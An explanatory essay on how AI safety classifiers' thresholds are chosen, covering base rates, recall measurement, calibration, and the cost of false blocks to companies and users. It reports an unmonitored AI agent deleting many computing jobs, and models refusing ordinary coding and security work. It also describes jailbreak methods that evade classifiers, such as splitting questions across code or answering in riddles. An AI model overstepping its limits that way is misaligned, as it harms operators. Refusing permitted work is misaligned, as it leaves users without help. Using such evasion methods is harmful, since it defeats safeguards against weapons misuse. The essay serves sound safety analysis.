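# How Costs and Competition Set the Thresholds of AI Safety Classifiers

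## What a safety classifier's threshold decides

A safety classifier is an automated system that scores requests to an AI model, or the model's answers, for a defined kind of harm, such as help with building a biological weapon. A high enough score triggers an action. The classifier is separate from the model it guards, and is often a smaller and cheaper model. Most models are trained to refuse some requests themselves, and the classifier adds a second layer of protection for cases where that training fails. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how well the model resists jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safeguards) without classifiers, and treats the production classifiers as extra protection. Most chat applications now run such classifiers on live traffic, according to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI models.

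Someone has to choose a safety classifier's threshold, the score above which the system acts. Lowering the threshold stops more harm but also blocks more innocent users. Companies are still working out where to set it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), for example, announces about 85% fewer biology-related blocks on its model Claude Fable 5.

### Where the classifier sits and what it sets off

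A classifier can read the request, the answer, or both together. Google advises developers to use input classifiers against requests that try to get around an application's rules, and output classifiers to catch harmful text that the model produces anyway. Each kind can miss attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who scattered the words of a dangerous question across the functions of a computer program, so that the input looked like ordinary code. Others had the model answer in riddles. In a mild example, a user asks how to make "winter's breath" from "sun's fire" and "sea's gift", and receives instructions for making hydrochloric acid that read like poetry when seen without the question.

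Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which scores the request, then scores the answer in batches as the model writes it, taking the request into account. Human testers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older pair of separate classifiers. A vulnerability counted as serious if it got more than five of eight weapons-related questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The exchange classifier had about half the older pair's rate of serious vulnerabilities and used about 50% more computation. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the checks cover files, web search results and stored memory as well as what the user typed, so a stranger's web page can trigger a block.

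The response to a flag varies. The system may refuse the request or fall back to a less capable model. Anthropic refuses attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning and uses fallback for most flagged biology and cybersecurity requests. If the user has switched fallback off, the conversation pauses. A flag can also go to a person. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) describes email screening that escalates from automatic clearance to an analyst's review, then a specialist's review, then automatic but reversible blocking. A company can also ban the user's account or restrict what the model will do for it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a model that can refuse more readily when the user already counts as potentially high risk.

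These differences affect which cases count as flagged. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial safety service, counts a case as flagged only if the service recommends that somebody act on it, not if the service only records it. Recording a harmless message does its sender no harm.

### Two error rates and the traffic behind them

The *base rate* is the share of a classifier's traffic that is truly harmful. *Recall* is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags, and a *miss* is a harmful case that it does not flag. A *false positive* is a harmless case that it flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. A *false block* is a false positive that stops a user's request or sends it to a weaker model. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful.

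Each threshold gives one pair of error rates, for misses and false positives, called the *operating point*. Changing the threshold doesn't require retraining the classifier. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026), which tests a detector for models that handle images as well as text, finds that a higher threshold reduces false refusals but lets more unsafe requests through. Bista and colleagues measured a similar tradeoff when they had Claude Sonnet 4 score emails for phishing and compared two ways of choosing the threshold. The stricter one cut the false-positive rate from 4.0% to 0.8%, but recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. With GPT-4o as the scorer, recall fell much further, from 88.7% to 56.4%, as the false-positive rate went from 1.5% to 0.1%. GPT-4o had returned only ten distinct scores, so there were few distinct thresholds to choose from.

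An operating point is also specific to the traffic it was set on. Researchers often set thresholds on *WildChat*, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set several monitors to flag 1% of a harmless pool drawn from *WildChat*. At the same thresholds, the monitors flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of a second pool of real conversations.

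### A hundred million exchanges

Suppose a service handles 100 million exchanges a day, and 100 of them, or one in a million, are harmful. Its classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 catches | 10 misses | 100 |
| Harmless | 50,000 false blocks | 99,949,900 | 99,999,900 |
| Total | 50,090 | 99,949,910 | 100,000,000 |

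Precision is 90 out of 50,090, or about 0.2%. For each harmful exchange that the classifier stops, it stops roughly 555 harmless ones. The volume, the base rate and the recall are assumptions, but 0.05% is a real figure: it is the share of live traffic that the final system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged during a month's trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5. (Strictly, that share includes rightful flags. With harm this rare the difference vanishes.)

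A better classifier would help, but its precision would still be low. Perfect recall would raise the number of catches from 90 to 100 and leave precision at about 0.2%. Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold would still leave 5,000 false blocks and a precision of 1.8%. There are a million harmless cases for every harmful one, so blocking even a tiny fraction of the harmless ones produces more false blocks than catches.

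Security engineers faced this problem long before chatbots. Axelsson's 2000 paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considers a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them traces of a break-in. Even a detector that caught every trace would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that the person on duty would already have stopped checking them.

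*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) gives the general formula, for tools that predict violent crime. It uses the base rate and how many times more likely a tool is to flag a true case than a false one. At a base rate of 1%, that ratio must reach 99 before half the flags are right. At one in a million, it must reach about a million. The classifier in the example has a ratio of 1,800, which is high compared with the paper's estimate of 4.3 for COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use.

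Test results can easily hide this, because test sets tend to contain about as many harmful examples as harmless ones. *SITO* warns that precision on such a balanced set reveals little about how many wrong flags a moderator will see. In the email study by Bista and colleagues, a small language model trained to spot phishing had a precision of 99.2% on a test set that was half harmful. When the researchers reduced the harmful share to 2% and kept the same threshold, precision dropped to about 71%. Miss rates also need to be interpreted in light of how common the harm is. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that a 1% failure rate means something very different for a rare harm than for a common one.

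*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) notes that at a fixed false-block rate, more harmless traffic means more false blocks. A service that doubles its honest users therefore doubles its wrongly blocked requests without catching any more attackers. These blocks also affect some users much more than others. In the paper's tests, even the reference detectors blocked between 9 and 18 of 70 harmless requests that shared a topic with harmful ones. With a false-block rate of 0.05% across all traffic, most users can go without ever being blocked while a virologist is blocked daily.

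Checking only where harm is more likely makes a larger share of interruptions correct. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through the example of a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of harmless interactions. Its precision, the share of interruptions that are attacks, is 8.3% when one interaction in a thousand is an attack and 47.6% when one in a hundred is. Limiting checks to high-value moments, such as large money transfers, raises the proportion of checked interactions that are attacks, but the defence then misses any attacks elsewhere.

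### When a suspicion is worth acting on

A precision of 0.2% sounds like failure. Whether it is depends on what each kind of error costs. Let *p* be the probability that a given exchange is harmful, C_fp the cost of a false positive and C_miss the cost of a miss. Flagging the exchange has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fp, since the flag does damage only if the exchange is harmless. Letting it through has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Flagging is therefore the cheaper choice when

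(1 − p) × C_fp < p × C_miss,

which rearranges to

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_miss).

The rule comes from decision theory, and Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) gives its standard form for classifiers. An error's cost is how much worse it is than the right decision in the same case, and the threshold depends only on the ratio of the two errors' costs. If the costs are equal, the threshold is 0.5, which ordinary learning algorithms use implicitly.

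Elkan's own example is a bank deciding whether to refuse a card payment. Refusing an honest customer costs the bank $20 through the customer's annoyance, plus the 2% it would have earned on the payment. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, plus a $20 benefit from catching the thief. On those figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 15%, and a $2,000 payment once it passes about 3%. The bank should therefore refuse many large payments that are probably honest.

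In the hundred-million example, the flags as a whole pay for themselves if 90 misses would cost more than 50,000 false blocks, that is, if one miss is worse than about 556 false blocks. For help with a pathogen that seems an easy test to pass. For an offensive limerick it does not. (The case that just clears the threshold is a harder one to justify than the average flag, because it is the least suspicious of the lot, and the rule applies to that case too.)

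Applying this rule requires a probability, and a classifier's score often isn't one. Elkan shows how a probability that is correct at one base rate changes at another, provided nothing else about the traffic has changed. Suppose a classifier is trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, and it gives a request a score of 0.9 that is correct for that mix. In traffic where one exchange in a million is harmful, the request's probability of being harmful is about nine in a million, so reading the score as a 90% chance of harm overstates the probability by a factor of 100,000.

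Perhaps for this reason, developers often work from a false-positive budget instead. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds in testing so that the classifiers would refuse 0.1% of *WildChat*. With a budget, developers don't have to estimate how harmful a catastrophe would be. But the budget still implies an unstated ratio between the harm of a false negative and the harm of a false positive, since every threshold is the right one for some such ratio.

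### Three ways to have fewer false blocks

A company that wants fewer false blocks can raise the threshold. Recall then falls, or at best stays the same, because the classifier ranks cases as before but blocks fewer of them.

A developer can also build a classifier that separates harmful requests from harmless ones more cleanly, which can reduce false positives without lowering recall. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares models with each one's threshold set to flag at most 5% of safe items. The paper's own model catches 78.6% of harmful requests, and the next best catches 66.1%. A DeepSeek model that nearly matches the paper's model on F1, a score that combines precision and recall, catches only 46.6% under that limit. Cunningham and colleagues report that between Anthropic's older design and its final one, refusals on live traffic fell from 0.073% to 0.050%, while the number of serious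 vulnerabilities testers found per attempt fell by almost three-quarters. The vulnerability rate doesn't measure recall, but both figures improved.

The same paper also shows how easily these two routes can be confused. It compares its 0.05% with the first generation's 0.38%, which *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported as the rise in refusals on 5,000 sampled conversations. But the 2026 paper's own version of the older design, with its threshold set on *WildChat*, refused only 0.073%. Much of the drop from 0.38% therefore need not come from the new architecture, and 0.073% is the fairer comparison.

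The remaining option is to redefine what counts as harmful. Suppose the company decides to permit a category that includes 40 of the 100 harmful exchanges in the example, and retrains the classifier to ignore them. If the classifier now catches 54 of the remaining 60, recall is still 90%, and reported misses have fallen from 10 to 6. Under the old definition, recall has fallen to 54%. Sometimes the new definition is better. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign, and expects to revise them. It argues for allowing searches for software flaws that other widely available models can already find, because defenders benefit from these searches. But unchanged recall doesn't show that a new definition is better, so the company still has to justify the change on its merits.

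The line can also move in the other direction. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls these requests the *safety margin*, and it can widen or narrow that margin. If a company announces only that it has reduced false blocks, outsiders can't tell which of the three routes it took. They would need to know the classifier's recall before and after the change, measured against the same definition of harm.

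### The claim in three premises

The cost rule doesn't specify whose costs to count. If a miss does a million times the damage of a false block, the threshold should be a probability of about one in a million. But if the company bears only a hundredth of the damage from a miss and all the damage from a false block, its own best threshold is about one in ten thousand. Even a careful company would then let through anything the classifier scores between the two thresholds.

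The claim that commercial pressure pushes classifiers toward missing more harm rests on three premises:

1. False blocks are frequent and visible, and the company pays for them.
2. Misses are rare and hard to see, and other people pay for most of them.
3. Rivals win the users whom a company blocks.

The first and third make a false block seem worse to the company, and the second makes a miss seem less bad. At least the idea that false blocks are more visible than misses has some support. Anthropic notifies users when a classifier diverts their request and invites them to report mistakes, whereas after a miss the user has what they asked for and no reason to write in.

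Testing the first premise requires evidence on complaints, support work and cancelled subscriptions. The second requires evidence on how often misses are discovered and who then bears the loss, and the third on where blocked users go. The conclusion could be false even if all three premises are true, because a company that fears a single catastrophe enough will give heavy weight to avoiding misses even if no one forces it to.

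## Measuring misses and false blocks before choosing a threshold

Before a company can weigh misses against false blocks, it needs to know how many of each a threshold produces. It can get a good count of false blocks from its own logs, but misses are much harder to count because they look like ordinary exchanges in the logs.

### Counting flags and searching for misses

In the hundred-million example, the classifier flags 50,090 exchanges in a day, or 0.05% of traffic. False positives can't outnumber flags, so the company knows before labelling any exchanges that its false-positive rate is at most about 0.05%. If labelling showed that one flag in a hundred was correct, the rate would fall only from 0.0501% to 0.0496%.

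The flag rate is an imperfect measure of friction. It counts a user twice if they reword a blocked question and try again, and it misses users who have given up asking about biology. But it is easy to collect and available every day. A company can even estimate it for safeguards that users never notice. In June 2026, Anthropic said that a hidden safeguard against using Claude Fable 5 to develop competing models would affect about 0.03% of traffic (quoted by the blogger Willison, 2026).

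To estimate recall, reviewers have to find harmful exchanges, including ones the classifier let through. If one exchange in a million is harmful, reviewers labeling at random will need to read 10 million, on average, to find ten harmful ones. For a 95% chance of finding at least ten, they need to read nearly 16 million. At a minute per exchange, labeling 10 million would take one person 83 years of full-time work.

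Ten examples are also too few to estimate recall precisely. If the classifier had flagged nine of them, estimated recall would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values consistent with the result) from 55% to almost 100%. Searching only for misses is even slower, because the day's ten misses lie among 99.9 million unflagged exchanges and reviewers would have to read about 10 million to find one.

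Reviewers can do better by using the classifier's scores. In *stratified sampling*, they divide the unflagged exchanges into bands by score and label a larger share of the higher-scoring bands. Suppose that eight of the ten misses lie among the 100,000 highest-scoring unflagged exchanges. The reviewers label all 100,000 and find the eight. They then label a random million of the remaining 99.85 million, which contain the other two misses, and most likely find nothing. But they could also find nothing if the miss rate were three per million, which would mean another 300 misses. So after 1.1 million labels, the reviewers can say only that recall is between 23% and 92%.

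*Importance sampling* replaces the bands with a chance of selection that rises continuously with an exchange's score. Each harmful exchange the reviewers find is weighted by the inverse of that chance. The estimate of recall is right on average but very unstable. If reviewers read one in a hundred of the low-scoring exchanges and one was harmful, it would count as a hundred misses, and the estimate would drop from 92% to about 45%.

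Both methods save the most work when misses score just below the threshold. A careless user's dangerous question plausibly scores there, but a determined attacker tries to get a low score, so the attacker's messages will end up in the band that reviewers sample least. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly call one harmless exchange in 100,000 harmful, they will report ten misses in that random million where there were probably none. A second reader can check those ten cases, but nobody can recheck the 999,990 exchanges that the first reader passed.

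### Harm collected on purpose

Because live traffic yields so few harmful examples, developers mostly measure recall on examples they have gathered or written themselves. Some hire experts to attack the system, which is called red-teaming. Others have a language model generate dangerous requests. Recall on such a set is easy to calculate, but whether it holds for live traffic depends on how closely the set resembles what real attackers send. Developers can't check this directly because they have seen so few real attacks.

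Red-team results also depend on the attackers' skill. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety disclosures, thezvi (2026) notes that the UK's AI Security Institute seems much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources, and doubts that even the institute is near the limit of what attackers could do. A classifier that stops every attack from one red team may still miss most attacks from a stronger one.

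Synthetic examples have problems too. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, describe building a Polish classifier for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. They asked an OpenAI model to write 200 extra self-harm prompts for training, but the cloud provider's content filter blocked all but 14. The team instead used a program that combined verbs, targets and contexts into grammatical sentences. Two hundred sentences from a few templates carry much less information than 200 requests from different people, so a confidence interval that treats the templated sentences as independent will be too narrow.

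The same paper includes a test set with the opposite shortage. The team tested its classifier on *Gadzi Język*, a set of 520 adversarial Polish prompts, and reported a small but statistically significant lead over a rival system in micro F1, a score that pools the decisions in all five categories. But 97% of the prompts carry the crime label, and Górski and colleagues calculated that a classifier that gave every input only that label would score 0.910.

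When the team fitted its own thresholds on *Gadzi Język*, the classifier flagged every safe text as crime. The set contained almost no safe text, so false positives on crime carried almost no penalty, and nothing in the fitting procedure kept the threshold high. Refitting on data that included safe texts gave usable thresholds but lowered recall on the adversarial prompts. The team published both results. The classifier had also appeared to lead a rival on the average of the five categories' separate scores, but that lead disappeared once the team tuned the rival's thresholds as carefully as its own.

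This error causes too much blocking, whereas commercial pressure is supposed to cause too little. A product team would have noticed it within minutes of launch, but would get no such warning if a test set overstated recall.

The paper documents two ways for that to happen. The team dropped one public benchmark that had looked ideal for testing after discovering that 899 of its 900 examples were already in the training data. They also warn that their best model's scores on *Gadzi Język* are probably too high, because they used that set to choose the model. A test set becomes a worse guide to performance on new inputs each time a team consults it while making choices.

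Breaking results down by language, user group or type of harm leaves few examples in each group. *Gadzi Język* has only four texts labelled vulgar in its test set. A classifier that caught all four would have a recall of 100%, but the confidence interval would extend down to 40%. Spreading 500 red-team prompts evenly over ten languages and five kinds of harm leaves ten for each combination, too few to tell a recall of 60% from one of 95%.

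There is enough harmless traffic to break it down by customer, and a low overall rate can mean a high rate for a few customers. Anthropic expected its safeguard to affect 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would affect roughly 30% of their requests or more.

### How a more accurate classifier can catch less

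Even a good test set can mislead a team that reads the wrong number from it. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. They trained a small Llama model to judge whether prompts and answers were safe, then tested it on public safety benchmarks, both with reasoning before the verdict and with an immediate verdict. In both modes, the model's score was the probability it gave to the word "Unsafe" rather than "Safe".

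Reasoning raised the model's overall accuracy to 80.6% at the default threshold of 0.5, with recall of 76.9%. But the model also flagged 15.3% of the safe texts, far too many for most products. The researchers therefore raised the threshold on each benchmark until the model flagged at most 1% of safe texts. Recall was then 40.0% without reasoning and 13.8% with it. On two benchmarks, the reasoning mode went from catching about nine in ten harmful answers to catching none.

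Accuracy at the default threshold counts a safe text that scores 0.51 and one that scores 0.99 as the same mistake, but the difference matters greatly at a strict threshold. Suppose a test contains 1,000 safe texts. A 1% limit on false positives allows ten, so the threshold has to be above the scores of the other 990. If the classifier gives 100 safe texts a score of 0.99, the threshold must be above 0.99, and every harmful text that scores 0.99 or less becomes a miss. Recall at a strict threshold therefore depends on the classifier's few most confident mistakes, which hardly affect its average accuracy.

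The model was more confident in those mistakes when it reasoned. Chegini and colleagues stopped it at each word of its reasoning and asked for a verdict. For one harmless text, the estimated probability of being unsafe rose from 9% to 99%. Without reasoning, scores tended to stay between 0.3 and 0.7, and the model was less certain of its wrong verdicts, so a higher threshold could filter them out. Combining the scores from the two modes kept most of the strengths of both.

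The result may not hold for reasoning in safety classifiers generally, because the researchers tested fairly small open models and better training might fix the overconfidence. But it does mean that a team choosing between two classifiers needs to compare their recall at the false-positive rate it intends to run. Even a 1% rate is twenty times the 0.05% in the running example. On a test set with 2,000 harmless texts, 0.05% is a single text, so the measured recall would depend on how high the top one or two harmless texts happened to score. Few public benchmarks are large enough to measure recall reliably at that rate.

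### Keeping a false-positive rate after launch

The false-positive rate can change after launch because an operating point depends on the traffic. Bista and colleagues begin with the example of a security team that receives 50,000 emails a day. If the team plans for a false-positive rate of 1% and the actual rate is 1.5%, about 750 legitimate emails a day reach its analysts instead of the expected 500.

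Their remedy, conformal calibration, sets the threshold by rank. They scored 2,000 emails known to be legitimate and flagged a new email only if at most 19 of the 2,000 scored as high or higher. If the new email is also legitimate and comes from the same population, it is equally likely to land at any of the 2,001 possible ranks. Its chance of landing in the top 20 and being flagged is just under 1%, even if the classifier's scores are not accurate probabilities. This was the stricter threshold in the earlier email test with Claude Sonnet 4, and it stayed within the 1% target that ordinary tuning exceeded.

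A stricter target requires more data. To guarantee 0.05% with the same 2,000 emails, the system could flag only messages that scored higher than all of them.

The guarantee also does not cover recall, which fell in the Claude test. It applies to legitimate emails as a whole, so the rate for one language or group of customers can be well above 1% as long as others are below it. It also requires future legitimate emails to resemble the calibration set. If the probability of any event differs by at most 2 percentage points between the two populations, the guaranteed limit rises from 1% to 3%. Emails known to be legitimate are already an unusual sample, because the system cleared them, an analyst checked them or a customer vouched for them. Bista and colleagues recommend matching the calibration sample to the expected traffic and repeating the whole calibration with fresh emails after every change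 to the classifier.

Changes in traffic do break such limits in practice. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) chose thresholds to flag at most 5% of safe inputs on one benchmark of images. On a second benchmark of images and text, the same thresholds flagged more than 5% of safe inputs on average across seven models, even after the researchers had corrected the scores to behave more like probabilities. They also reworded each model's classification instructions in 15 ways that kept the task the same. The probability a model gave that an input was unsafe typically had a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30 across the rewordings. Rewording a classifier's instructions may therefore change its rates of misses and false blocks even if the threshold stays the same.

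A live service can quickly correct this kind of drift in its false-positive rate because the flag rate will rise, but a drift in recall hardly changes the flag rate.

### Traffic that the classifier never scores

Recall is normally measured only on the traffic that a classifier scores. *Effective recall* is measured on all harmful traffic, including any that bypasses the classifier. If a classifier catches 90% of the harmful exchanges it scores, but a fifth of all harmful exchanges bypass it, effective recall is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. Lowering the threshold can't raise effective recall above 80%.

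Anthropic disclosed such a route in August 2026 in its *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses how its models could contribute to a catastrophe. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 its biological-weapons classifiers had not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with the models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated about 133 million exchanges.

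The cause was a setting meant for internal use, which turned off both blocking and the logging of flags, so reviewers received no flags from the contractors' traffic. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, 133 million exchanges should produce about 66,500 flags even if all of them are harmless. A count of zero on that much traffic almost certainly means the classifier is off, so a company can use false positives to check that it is running. Sending known harmful test requests through every route would be a more direct check.

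Afterwards, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed on the platforms during the period. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random, and found a few potentially dual-use conversations but no clearly concerning misuse. This is somewhat reassuring, but the search was itself a classifier with unknown recall, and staff didn't read the transcripts it did not mark.

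Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It concedes that someone intent on building a weapon could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, which did their own vetting. Its previous report in February overlooked the platforms, and Anthropic has now raised its rating of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". It says the discovery makes "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. thezvi thinks this is the right worry, and guesses that someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers has quite possibly just found a way around them.

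How much traffic a gap leaves unscored is a poor guide to the harm it allows. If the service in the running example had left 133 million exchanges unscored over eleven months, about 0.4% of its traffic, and harm were spread evenly, effective recall would fall only from 90% to 89.6%. But people with harmful aims look for unguarded routes, and a few of them could move most of the harmful traffic into that 0.4%.

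Partial coverage lowers effective recall in the same way. Anthropic also monitors recorded internal traffic for signs that its AI agents are misbehaving. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), these monitors read 25% of the most consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of some other agent traffic. A monitor with a recall of 90% that reads 0.2% of exchanges catches 0.18% of the harmful ones. It can still reveal recurring behaviour, since it has about a five-in-six chance of catching at least one of a thousand independent repetitions, but it is nearly useless against a single damaging act. The commentary describes an incident in which an agent outside the monitoring deleted a large number of computing jobs, which people discovered because the jobs were missing.

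### Which mistakes get corrected

In principle, the statistical tools work equally well for both kinds of error. A company could apply conformal calibration to a few hundred confirmed harmful requests and get a guaranteed recall, but the guarantee would hold only while new attacks resembled the old ones. Attackers change their approach when a classifier stops them, while harmless users mostly keep asking the same kinds of things, so a guarantee about recall goes out of date much sooner than one about false positives.

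A team that can't tell whether its classifier's recall is 23% or 92% may set a low threshold and accept more false blocks. Anthropic's safety margin is one such policy. After launch, however, most new evidence concerns false blocks. If the threshold is too low, the team can see the high flag rate within a day and find the affected requests through users' complaints. It can then raise the threshold and see the rate fall the next morning. If the threshold is too high, another ten or thirty misses a day go unnoticed among 100 million exchanges, and nothing prompts the team to lower the threshold.

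Over many such adjustments the threshold will tend to drift upwards, even if everyone on the team cares more about harm than about complaints. A team can guard against this by setting a minimum recall on a red-team set that nobody uses for tuning, and testing every proposed change against it. Somebody then has to keep paying experts to write new attacks, because a classifier can still pass an old test while missing newer attacks.

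## What a false block costs the company

Most of what a team learns after launch concerns false blocks, but counting them doesn't measure the harm to the company. A false block may cause users to lose work, trust the company less, cancel subscriptions or buy from rivals. The company may also spend staff time on complaints and use computing that nobody pays for. Many users have described lost work, and researchers have measured annoyance. Much less is known about how many customers leave, although this matters most.

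### Lost work and complaints

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026), and users soon complained about its filters. One of them posted *Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) Usage Policy Violations* on the forum of Cursor, a code editor that offers several companies' models. The model had found more than 160 wrongly encoded files in the user's project and had begun repairing them when Anthropic's filter stopped it. A block partway through a long task may do more damage than a refused question, because a half-finished repair can be worse than none.

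In April, users filed over 30 reports on GitHub of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, blocking seemingly harmless content, according to SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, which draws on The Register. The examples include prompts in Russian, cybersecurity teaching material, and requests from users Anthropic had already approved for security work.

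The figure counts people annoyed enough to file a public bug report. It can't be converted to a false-positive rate without the number of sessions, and Opus 4.7 was out for only the second half of April. The service in the running example would make 1.5 million false blocks a month, so 30 public reports would be one for every 50,000 false blocks.

Some of the support work falls on other companies. In another Cursor thread, *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, Cursor's support team acknowledges "a lot of false positives on legit code", says Cursor can't change the filter, and offers to pass the case on to Anthropic. In the meantime, it suggests GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro or Anthropic's own Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic avoids the cost of answering that user, but Cursor is suggesting two of its rivals' models.

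Lost trust is harder to measure. In the Hacker News post *Claude Code Opus 4.7 keeps checking on malware*, a subscriber who pays $200 a month complains that the model keeps checking whether ordinary code is malware and once refused to help with a parser. The complaint seems to be about the model's own behavior rather than a classifier, but a customer has little reason to care which of the two caused the problem.

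### How people react to a refusal

The largest study of user reactions, *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025), uses Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two models' answers to their prompt and vote for the better one. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and trained a language model on them to recognise refusals. The model classified 88% of held-out replies correctly, and Pasch then used it to sort the answers in 49,938 comparisons. The study distinguishes *ethical* refusals, which cite safety, law or propriety, from *technical* refusals, which cite something the model can't do, such as look up today's gold price.

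| Type of reply | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Pasch estimates that an ethical refusal lowers the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21, after adjusting for which models were competing, how the opponent responded and how long the replies were. One possible reason for the difference is that people hear an ethical refusal as a judgement of their motives, though the votes don't record voters' reasons.

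Many of the ethical refusals were probably unnecessary. OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag 70% of the refused prompts, including some about light-hearted jokes and cheating in video games. Refusals of unflagged prompts were the least popular, winning 7% of the time, compared with 11% for flagged prompts. Refusals of prompts about illegal activity won 15% of the time and tied 51%. So people are somewhat more forgiving when a refusal has an obvious reason, but they still seldom prefer it.

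The user's intent may matter even less than that. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked people to rate how ethically appropriate a chatbot's replies were. How the chatbot responded explained about 22% of the variation in the ratings, and the user's intent explained 0.04%. False and rightful blocks both make people unhappy, so a company that watches only satisfaction scores will have trouble telling them apart.

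People may even prefer a wrong answer to no answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 participants each judged 18 exchanges with an AI system. They were most satisfied with correct answers, then with invented ones, and least with refusals, although they recognised that the invented answers were less accurate. Explaining a refusal raised satisfaction when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent. The refusals were either unexplained or attributed to missing or conflicting information, never to ethics. Safety refusals may annoy people more, since Pasch found a larger penalty for ethical refusals than for technical ones.

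All three studies concern outright refusals. When a classifier has a fallback, the user often gets an answer from a weaker model instead. The closest comparison in the Arena data is a reply that voices ethical concerns but attempts the task anyway. Those replies beat an ordinary answer 27% of the time, compared with 4% for ethical refusals. Fallback probably avoids much of the annoyance of a refusal, at least when the weaker model can do the task.

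### Whether blocked users leave

A lost vote on a free website costs the company nothing directly. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied something closer to a financial cost: whether a refused user sends another message. People who send risky prompts tend to leave early whether or not the model refuses, so simply comparing refused and answered users would mislead. But a chatbot's output is partly random, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers it. Kireyev used this as a natural experiment, comparing what users did after near-identical prompts in two public collections of conversations.

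In seven of the thirteen combinations of model and dataset that gave precise enough estimates, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no distinguishable effect. The adjustment made a big difference for some models. For Koala-13b, an early open chatbot, it shrank the gap from 21 points to 3. A company that relies on the raw gap in its logs could overstate the effect of refusals several times over.

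The reaction also depends on who is asking. With the same version of GPT-4o, the drop after a refusal was 7.6 points in a general sample of conversations and 2.9 points in a sample weighted towards risky prompts. In one pool of GPT-3.5 users, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal were attempts to make the refused request again or push it further. An engagement chart would count those users as retained, although their continuing wasn't a sign of contentment.

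Kireyev doesn't measure cancelled accounts, and someone who abandons a conversation may return within the hour. The paper cites a 2020 study of a banking chatbot, in which a single failure to make progress came before about 45% of long-term abandonments. That figure covers only people who left. The cost of a block depends on how many of the people who meet a failure then leave, and that share could be tiny even if everyone who left had met one.

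The method wouldn't carry over easily to classifiers, because a classifier that reads only the request will usually treat identical prompts identically. The method failed on Llama-2-13b-chat for the same reason. That model refused 68% of risky prompts, so predictably that there was little left to compare. But a company can use the classifier's scores, which would work better. Users whose requests scored just above the threshold should closely resemble users whose requests scored just below it. Comparing how many of each are still customers three months later would give a fair estimate of how many the blocks drove away.

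The public evidence on customers switching models consists of reports. In September 2026, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* quoted Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes customers' requests among AI models. According to Perla, the company's users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its safety interventions. A routing company could measure this from its own traffic, but the article gives no figures for how much traffic moved or how much of that movement was due to the interventions. Perla also has a business interest in customers using several models.

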